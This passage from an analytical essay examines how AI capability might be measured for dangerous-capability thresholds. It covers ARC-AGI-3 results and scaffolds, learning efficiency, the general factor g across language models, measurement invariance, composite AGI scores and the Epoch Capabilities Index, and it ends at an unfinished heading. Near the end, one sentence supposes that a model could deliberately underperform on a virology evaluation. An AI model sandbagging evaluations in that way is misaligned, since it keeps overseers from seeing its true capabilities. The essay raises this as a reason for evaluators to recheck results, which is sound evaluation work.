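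The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, since the foundation left out games that fewer people could finish. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum writer complains that the scoring guarantees high human results and penalizes anything below human level. That is a fair objection to the foundation's launch comparison of humans at 100% with AI below 1%. It is a weaker objection to comparisons of AI models over time, because every model is scored by the same rule.

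Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, in two scaffolds. In the simpler one, the model kept only the notes it chose to write down, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The other scaffold also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, and the model scored up to 99.9% at about $340 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still had a gap between scaffolds, scoring 70.3% in the simpler one and 100% in the other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the simpler scaffold, at 81.2%.

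### What high scores show

With its full reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The model can evidently work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from very little interaction. It took notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next.

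ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and still doesn't apply the label to Astra. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Even so, older conclusions need to be reexamined. Aguilera Briones found that skill-acquisition definitions did not support calling the AI of the time generally intelligent, based partly on the 24% competition score from 2025.

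Counting moves also controls for only a small part of what Chollet wanted. It leaves out everything the model learned before the game began, which for a large language model is an enormous amount. A high score therefore shows that a trained model adapts efficiently, but not that the process of producing it was efficient.

Some of the skill may also come from extensive training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of the test, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this has happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colors ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colors nor the test. For ARC-AGI-3,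 the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such training harder.

### Aptitude for one family of puzzles

A deeper criticism is that the tests may measure only skill at colored-grid puzzles. Some very limited programs that could not help anyone build a weapon do surprisingly well on them. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on only these puzzles, for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 per task.

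Success may not even carry over from one game to another. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the scaffolds on the other public games. A scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the score was 0% with or without it.

The large models at the top of the table are not puzzle specialists. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks ARC-AGI-3 draws on the same abilities as the year's AI proofs in mathematics, such as planning and exploration. That is plausible, but nearly every measure of AI ability rose in 2026, so simultaneous gains on the test and in mathematics aren't much evidence that one predicts the other. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody had established the original test's validity, and that this would require large studies of how scores relate to performance on other tasks.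 Without such evidence, a regulator can't say what a score of 90% implies about any particular harm.

### The early-warning argument

The best reason to use learning efficiency in thresholds is that it might cover the dangers that tests of goal achievement miss. The argument runs:

1. Some future dangers are unforeseen, so nobody has a test for them.
2. Efficient learners acquire unforeseen skills sooner than inefficient ones.
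3. Therefore, a measure of learning efficiency gives early warning of dangers that no specific test covers.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, though people can easily overstate it. ARC Prize, which studies how efficiently AI acquires new skills, did not foresee that AI would overtake its human baseline for efficiency within six months of the launch of ARC-AGI-3. But it misjudged when a known ability would arrive, rather than failing to imagine the ability. The dangers that companies set thresholds for today, such as engineered viruses and automated cyberattacks, had been described long before AI could contribute to them. The premise justifies adding a general measure to the specific tests, but not replacing them with it.

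Premise 2 is true by definition if both systems get the same experience. In practice, developers can supply far more experience for some skills than for others. A slow learner that needs 10,000 examples to acquire a skill will have it within fifteen minutes if a program can generate a million examples a day. An efficient learner that needs only ten examples of another skill will take ten weeks if each example is a week-long laboratory experiment.

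*ARC-AGI-3* gives reason to doubt the premise. It finds that AI can automate work in fields where the model already has enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly, and it predicts that investment will decide which fields come next. If so, a regulator who wants to know which skill AI will acquire next might learn more from what companies are paying to train on than from any puzzle score. Astra's later result may mean that AI now depends less on prior knowledge, but games that require almost no knowledge can't show whether it does.

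The premise is more convincing for skills that nobody can practice much. There are few records of successful attacks on power grids, for instance, and each grid is different. A developer can't easily teach a system such a skill by training it on large amounts of data, so the system would have to learn it from a handful of cases or adapt what it knows from other areas.

The tests have a mixed record as an alarm. The foundation's paper credits ARC-AGI-1 with being the only benchmark to pinpoint the late-2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents built on such models became a commercial success over the following year. Detecting that arrival counts in the test's favor, though it is a single case and the assessment comes from the test's own makers. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had hardly risen in the preceding years, while language models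 kept improving on other benchmarks, so anyone who watched only that test would have missed the progress.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose with very little warning. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on July 9, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on September 2, 55 days later. If OpenAI had set a threshold at 50%, its models would have gone from far below it to far above it in a single release. The best models now score so close to 100% that the test can't measure further gains. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027.

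The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. A sharp rise in learning efficiency is a good reason to rerun the tests for specific dangerous skills and to look for dangers they don't cover. But a low efficiency score doesn't justify relaxing precautions, because a developer may have trained the model in a dangerous skill using large amounts of data.

### Harm requires skill

Harm comes from what a system can do, which is an argument for using goal achievement in thresholds and against using learning efficiency. A company that put stronger safeguards on only the fast learner in the example above would leave half of the danger in place.

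Supporters of the efficiency view can reply that a model can gain skills after its release. Anyone who has its weights can train it further, and the more efficiently it learns, the less data and money they need to give it a dangerous skill that it lacked when the developer tested it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much an outsider can achieve with a freely available model. Frieder compressed the model to run on modest hardware, built scaffolds for the two tests and used further training for one submission to each. The best submissions scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder credits these scores to many design choices together, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

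This reply is strong for models whose weights are public or poorly protected. It is weaker for models kept on the developer's own servers, because the developer controls any further training, though users can still teach such a model something by putting examples in their prompts. Learning efficiency is therefore a better basis for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or how well to guard them, than for deciding whether to let customers use the model.

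Chollet suggests training a system on one game and then measuring how much experience it needs to reach a set level of skill at related games that its developers have never seen. For a dangerous capability threshold, evaluators could do the same with harmless laboratory procedures or simulated networks instead of puzzles, and estimate how many examples or how much money an attacker would need to bring the model up to a dangerous level. The estimate would concern the kind of skill that the threshold is meant to guard against.

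By learning efficiency, System B ranks first because it solves 90% of unfamiliar puzzles after a few examples. System C ranks second with middling puzzle results, and System A ranks last at 20%, despite its store of facts. System C's 20-hour tasks don't improve its rank, because finishing a long task with tools doesn't show how efficiently the system learned to do it.

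## Intelligence as a general factor behind many abilities

Legg and Hutter began with a definition of intelligence and then looked for ways to measure it, as did Chollet. Psychologists who study human ability began with test scores instead. They gave people many different tests and inferred abilities from how the scores were related. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that one general ability, which he called g, contributed to performance on all of them.

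Studies since then have continued to find that people's scores on different ability tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and even in dogs and orangutans.

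This conception is attractive for setting capability thresholds. If one general ability also underlies everything an AI model can do, evaluators could measure it with harmless tests and infer how good the model is at dangerous tasks.

### From test scores to g

If a large group of people takes three tests and the scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.6, the correlation matrix contains 0.6 for each pair and 1 for each test's correlation with itself.

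| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Puzzles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

A statistician first rescales each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ, is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of this total as possible. The three weights must be equal because the tests are interchangeable.

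Multiplying the matrix by the weights (1, 1, 1) shows how much the sum captures. Each row gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so the result is the same weights multiplied by 2.2. Such weights are called an eigenvector, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the variance that the component captures, so the first component accounts for 2.2/3, or 73%, of the total variance in scores. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.4 and account for 13% each. If the tests were unrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1, and no component would stand out.

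The 73% is a little flattering, because a principal component also absorbs some luck and some skill that matters to only one test. Factor analysis in the strict sense keeps these apart:

score on a test = loading × g + a remainder specific to that test

A test's loading is the strength of its link to g. If g is the only thing two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Each loading in the example is therefore the square root of 0.6, about 0.77, and g accounts for 60% of the variance rather than 73%.

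The number of tests also affects the first component's share of the variance. When k tests all correlate at r, that share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. At a correlation of 0.6, it is 73% for three tests and 63% for twelve. Percentages from studies that used different methods and different numbers of tests are therefore hard to compare.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

A single general factor doesn't explain all the correlations between tests. Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a puzzle test, so there must be narrower factors between g and the individual tests. Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary mental abilities" in 1938, such as verbal fluency and spatial visualization. John Carroll later surveyed decades of factor studies and arranged the abilities in three levels. Psychologists merged this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and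 John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

| Level | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The general factor | g |
| Middle | About 16 broad abilities | Fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing, processing speed |
| Base | Many narrow abilities | Quantitative reasoning, reading comprehension |

The best-known distinction in the middle level is Cattell's, between fluid ability and crystallized ability (comprehension-knowledge in the table), which draws on stored knowledge. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test fluid ability. The classic test of it in people is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a grid. Vocabulary tests measure crystallized ability well. Fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability grows (*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, 2025), so a single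 score would hide both changes.

A test that uses words can measure reasoning rather than crystallized ability. For example, working out the next letter in A, C, E, G takes reasoning, though it uses the alphabet. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes this point against people who want to keep language out of intelligence tests for AI, and argues that language is a basic human mental capacity rather than a stock of learned facts.

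In CHC terms, System A has extraordinary crystallized ability and poor fluid ability, and System B is the reverse. The two abilities correlate in people, so such lopsided profiles are rare and a single number describes a person fairly well. Whether a single number describes an AI model equally well depends on whether abilities also correlate in models, and why.

### What g is

Psychologists agree that the correlations exist but have argued for a century about what causes them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain, and others have linked it to a particular brain network. On all these views, g is a real thing that makes people better or worse at every test.

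Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind consists of 100 small, unrelated elements, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 elements, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Three such tests would produce the matrix above, including the 73%.

Two newer theories also explain the general factor without a single cause. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway argue that people use overlapping sets of mental processes on different tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) sums up the dispute by distinguishing psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, which would be a cause.

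Independently built sets of tests yield nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95. This may be the best evidence for a real g, but Thomson's theory also predicts it, because any large set of tests will draw on almost all the elements.

The theories have different implications for a threshold. If g is a cause, a model with more of it will be better at everything, including tasks that nobody has tested. If tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes, a score predicts a dangerous ability only to the extent that the ability uses those processes too. Training a model directly on the tests would then raise its score without necessarily improving its other abilities.

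### AI models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac analyzed AI models as if the models were people taking a set of tests. In March 2024, they collected the scores of 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed models too similar to one another, which left 591. They sorted the 12 tests they used into four of the CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, knowledge of particular fields, and reading and writing.

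Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The tests did not separate into the four CHC abilities. A model with all four produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Ilić and Gignac instead used the general factor plus one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading.

They admit that this did not test fluid ability fairly. Two of their three fluid tests consisted of mathematics problems, and the third involved identifying the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog. They named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or merely achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. Krakauer goes further than they did, citing them as having concluded that it reflects achievement.

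Later studies also found a strong general factor across ordinary benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer collected the published scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first component captured 90% of the variance.

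Krakauer also claims that the general factor has weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. However, these figures come from only eight and four models, respectively.

Four models are far too few to establish whether a general factor exists. As a check on other results, Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relationship between the four benchmarks, and the first component still captured 64% or more of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. Chance would produce a share that high more often with four models. The 64% is therefore no evidence of a general factor, and only very weak evidence that an earlier one broke up.

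The evidence for a smaller fall is somewhat better. On all five benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% to 77% between two groups of seven models each. The second group came out between April and September 2024, mostly before the reasoning models, so those models can't explain the drop. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialize. The best models may also have been running out of room to improve on the easier benchmarks, which shrinks the differences between models and can weaken correlations.

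Krakauer also subtracts the general component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, which he reads as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction makes negative correlations almost inevitable. Once each model's overall level is removed, its remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the arithmetic alone gives an average correlation of −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

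The general factor looks much weaker when the tests come from psychology laboratories. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on text versions of 13 tasks designed for people, such as repeating digits backward and naming a color while ignoring a conflicting word. The first component captured only 39% of the variance in scores.

| Study | AI models | Tests | Share of variance |
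|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmark tests | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 human laboratory tasks | 39% |

Differences in method and in the number of tests explain part of this spread, but the choice of tests probably explains more. Popular benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and school-style problem solving in text, and similar tests will correlate.

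Hou and colleagues also checked whether the human grouping of abilities applies to AI models. They sorted the 13 tasks into five groups that psychologists use, including working memory and social reasoning, and asked whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped to predict its score on the remaining one. The psychologists' groups gave no reliable advantage, as about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes predicted scores at least as well. The test usually detected the groups in simulated data where they were about as distinct as they are in people, so a lack of statistical power alone doesn't explain the result. The result covers only open-weight models, none of them among the strongest.

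### Reasons the factor may be an artefact

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. A general factor across AI models could arise in a similar way.

For AI models, the closest counterpart to a child's age is the release date. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across the years. Krakauer tested this explanation by removing the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77% but remained statistically significant, so time inflates the factor without accounting for all of it.

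Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analyzed 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. This factor tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When the analysis included size as a separate influence and allowed for scores leveling off near 0% and 100%, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variance. In Hou and colleagues' data, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of size, and removing the effect of size cut the component's share of the variance from 39% to 27%. The tasks in both studies still tended to correlate after the correction for size.

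Nobody has removed the effects of training data and deliberate tuning. Most models learn from much the same internet text. Developers know the popular benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them, and a company that can afford to do this for one benchmark can usually afford to do it for all. Neither effect has a close parallel in human testing, where psychologists keep the questions secret and the test-takers don't come from a handful of companies.

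Even the idea of a population of models is doubtful. Psychologists sample people from a population that exists independently of the test, whereas developers often choose which models to release based on how well they did on the benchmarks. Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac had to discard 85% of the models on their original list.

An artefact can still be useful for prediction. Someone who knows only a child's shoe size can make a decent guess at the child's vocabulary. But the guess becomes useless if all the children are the same age, and giving a child bigger shoes doesn't improve their vocabulary. Thresholds have both problems. Regulators will mostly compare the newest models from a few leading developers, and these models are similar in age and size. The developers also have reasons to tune their models to whatever test the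 regulator picks.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and in AI

Companies often compare a model's score with that of human experts. The comparison assumes that the test measures the same ability in both, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition in *Position*: a test is invariant if people and AI models with the same level of the ability have the same chances of getting each score.

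To check this, a researcher writes the score on each question as

score = α + λ × ability + noise

α reflects how easy the question is, and λ is its loading. The researcher estimates both separately for people and for models. If λ differs, the question is a better indicator of the ability in one group than in the other. If α differs, the question is easier for one group at the same level of ability. Psychologists routinely run such checks before comparing groups such as speakers of two languages.

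The clearest failures so far come from personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found factor loadings in models that differed substantially from those in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers could look consistent by the usual reliability statistic even when the five personality traits the test should measure did not appear. Ilić and Gignac's ability tests were also extremely reliable, but that shows only that the tests measure something consistently.

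Evidence from ability tests is more indirect than evidence from personality tests, but it also points to large differences between models and people. When Hou and colleagues asked models to repeat nine-digit strings, the models got 75% right, against 33% for people. When the models had to repeat three digits in reverse order, they got 61% right, against 96% for people. No single level of short-term memory fits both results. The digits stayed visible to the models, so repeating them required copying rather than memory.

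Haznitrama and colleagues adapted Raven's matrices and two other psychological tests and gave them to ten models. People solved 81% of the picture matrices but about 44% of a version made of letters and symbols, whereas models did better on the version without pictures. The models' scores on the picture version, a leading test of fluid ability in people, had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models is a very small sample, and the picture version may have tested how well the models see. That would be a failure of invariance, meaning the test measures different things in models and people, since few people fail Raven's test because they can't make out the shapes.

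Two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. Their patterns of difficulty matched people's about as closely as one person's matches another's. Both were among the strongest models in the study, and both are now about a year old or more. The mismatch may therefore shrink as models improve, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

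According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), on school-type exams models often preserve much of the human order of questions from easy to hard, but how well they do so varies widely between subjects and tests.

This affects any threshold defined by a human score. Even if human virologists who score 80% on a written test can usually rescue a failed experiment, evaluators can't assume the same of a model with that score. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop new ones for it. That seems too sweeping for dangerous capability evaluations, because a test made of realistic virology problems is useful even if it was designed for humans. Evaluators only need to stop automatically inferring human-level ability outside the test from a human-level score.

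### What a general factor could do for a threshold

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) recommends testing specialized systems on the tasks they were built for and general systems for the abilities they could bring to new tasks. This advice is hard to apply to a dangerous general-purpose model, because regulators worry about particular tasks but can't test them all. A general factor could help predict how the model would perform on the tasks they don't test.

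There is some evidence that it would. *Quantifying construct validity* left out one of its 19 tasks at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker models' results on the missing task to predict the stronger models' results. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. A regulator would want to make the same kind of prediction about a new, more capable model. But the method used several factors rather than one, and all the tasks were similar text puzzles, so how well it would work for laboratory or hacking skills is unknown.

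Even a strong correlation leaves substantial uncertainty about whether a particular model has a dangerous ability. Suppose an ability correlates at 0.8 with the general factor, both follow a bell curve across models, and the ability becomes dangerous at one standard deviation above the average. If a regulator sets the threshold at one standard deviation above average on the general factor, about 37% of the models just below it would have the ability at a dangerous level. To reduce that share to 5%, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to the average, and half of all models would then need stronger safeguards.

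That is an unreasonable burden if crossing the threshold means expensive safeguards or a halt, but not if it means another week of testing. A general factor is therefore better for deciding which models to examine more closely than for deciding which are dangerous. Even then, like Legg and Hutter's average, it could miss a model that is good only at designing pathogens.

A general factor is also hard to use as a fixed threshold because its scores are relative. An IQ of 100 means average for a person's age group, and a model's score likewise shows its position among the models in the analysis. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, a model from 2023, to 100 for o1-preview, from 2024. If a regulator recalculated such a scale every year, a model could drop below a fixed line only because other models had improved. The regulator could prevent this by freezing the list of models and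 the weight given to each test, but the tests would stop distinguishing between models as scores approached 100%. Any score built from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, therefore has to link old tests to new ones.

The general factor may be most useful for catching bad measurements. If a model does far worse on a virology test than its general level predicts, evaluators have reason to recheck the result. The model may really be weak in virology, perhaps because the developer removed the subject from its training data. But the evaluators may also have failed to bring out its best performance, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

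A general factor estimated from knowledge-heavy benchmarks like those Ilić and Gignac used would probably rank System A first, System C second and System B last. One estimated from human intelligence tests, where fluid reasoning is among the strongest indicators of g, would probably reverse that order. Neither factor would measure System C's ability to complete long tasks with tools.

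## Combining abilities in one score or keeping them apart

Factor analysis uses the data to calculate how much each test contributes to a general score. Researchers who want to know how close AI has come to human ability often choose the tests and the weights themselves. Their scores are easier to interpret than a statistical factor, but someone has to decide whether a strength in one area should make up for a weakness in another.

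### The comparison with a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They adapted ten domains from CHC theory and gave each 10 points out of 100. A model needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
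|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story the user shared the day before | 0 | 0 |
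| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without making up facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, though developers can partly make up for the weak memory with long prompts and search tools.

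Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and a person grades the model, so developers can't raise the score just by training on a published answer key. But two graders can give the same model different scores, which would be awkward for a legal threshold that a company has reason to dispute.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A current model would almost certainly score higher, at least in reasoning, because that domain includes ARC-AGI puzzles and the best models now solve nearly all of them.

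A well-educated adult is an odd standard for judging danger. The tests deliberately leave out specialist know-how, so a model could earn all 100 points without a virologist's knowledge, and having that knowledge would earn it no extra points.

### Penalizing uneven abilities

Adding up points lets a model compensate for a total failure in one domain with good results in the others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind with no memory or no reasoning isn't general, however good it is at everything else. Fourati replaces the ordinary mean with a family of means:

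M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in the n domains, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, M is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1, M is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

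An imaginary model that scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an ordinary mean of 810/10 = 81. Its geometric mean is 0, because a product that contains a zero is zero. The same model therefore looks very capable, with a gap, under the ordinary mean and looks as if it has no general ability at all under the geometric mean.

Fourati avoids this collapse by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. The imaginary model then has a geometric mean of about 23 and a final score of about 34. However, nothing about the model determines the floor, and a floor of one thousandth would raise the geometric mean to about 46.

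The same problem affects the published results. Fourati gives GPT-4 a final score of 7%. GPT-5 gets 24%, down from an ordinary mean of 58%, which is one point above the figure in the table. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but it would be zero without the floor because the model scored zero for memory storage.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides up the abilities, because a zero lowers the overall score much more when the ability is its own domain than when it is averaged with others. GPT-5 got 60% for auditory processing because it was perfect at recognizing speech and fairly good at speaking, although it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing the sounds within words. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within that domain as well, the domain's score falls from 60% to nearly zero.

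Fourati supports the new measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the model's ARC-AGI-2 scores, which range from 10 to 18% across versions. This is weak evidence because the new measure and ARC-AGI-2 use unrelated scales, so there is no reason for their scores to match.

### Harmless on average, dangerous in one domain

Neither mean works as a danger threshold. Suppose laboratory biology were one of the ten domains, and a specialist model scored 95 in it and 10 in each of the others, while a mediocre model scored 20 in all ten. Both means would be higher for the mediocre model, even though the specialist is far more capable in laboratory biology.

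| | Biology | Each of the other nine | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95 | 10 | 18.5 | about 13 |
| Mediocre model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Under both rules, a threshold of 19 would require stronger safeguards for the mediocre model but not for the specialist. Penalizing unevenness makes this error worse by moving the specialist further below the threshold. It would also give developers an easy way to avoid regulation. If a developer switched off hearing in a model that scores 90 in every domain, the model's geometric mean would drop to 0, but it would be just as useful to a terrorist using it through text.

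Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the risks of rapid AI progress, that AI need not match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous; "it just needs to surpass enough of them". Pachocki adds that the more human abilities AI surpasses, the harder it becomes to tell exactly how capable it is. The essay calls for safety standards that AI must meet before development continues. A regulator who waited for human-level ability in everything would set those standards too late.

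Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree. They define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and say that either may arrive before or after it. Pandemic AI can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and Cyberwarfare AI can carry out sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure. They also warn that their total score can mislead, and recommend publishing a model's score in each domain alongside it.

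Fourati's argument about bottlenecks still holds when a single attack requires several abilities. If an attack requires biological knowledge, planning and the ability to spot mistakes, a model that lacks one of these will fail however good it is at the others. Anterola and colleagues' formula works the same way, because it multiplies the chances of success across the phases of an attack. But hearing isn't a bottleneck for a written virology protocol. A threshold must therefore depend only on the weakest of the abilities that a particular danger requires. Each danger also needs its own threshold, because being capable of one catastrophe is enough to make a system dangerous.

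### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages have another problem, which is that they depend on which tests a model took. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Psychologists deal with this through item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In a common version:

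chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the person's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats each benchmark as a single question and uses an AI model's score on the benchmark in place of the chance of a correct answer. It then estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

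Say there are two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 160, and a is 0.1 for both.

| | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 130 | 50% | 5% |
| Middle model | 145 | 82% | 18% |
| New model | 160 | 95% | 50% |

If the old model took only the easy benchmark and the new model took only the hard one, each would score 50%, and nobody could compare them. They can be compared if the middle model took both benchmarks. By the formula, its 82% on the easy benchmark puts it 15 points above that benchmark, and its 18% on the hard one puts it 15 points below. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder than the easy one, and the new model is 30 points better than the old one. Epoch AI can use chains of such overlaps to compare models released years apart, even though the older benchmarks are now too easy for new models.

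The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. In June 2026, it scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (range about 159 to 166) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range about 159 to 165). A threshold of 162 would have fallen between the two scores, although their ranges overlap too much to tell which model was more capable.

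Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. It therefore publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index, the most relevant to thresholds, includes many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. But a cybersecurity score of 160 means only that a model does as well on those benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Evaluators would still need to determine what such a model can do to a real network.

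### Anthropic's use of the index to detect acceleration

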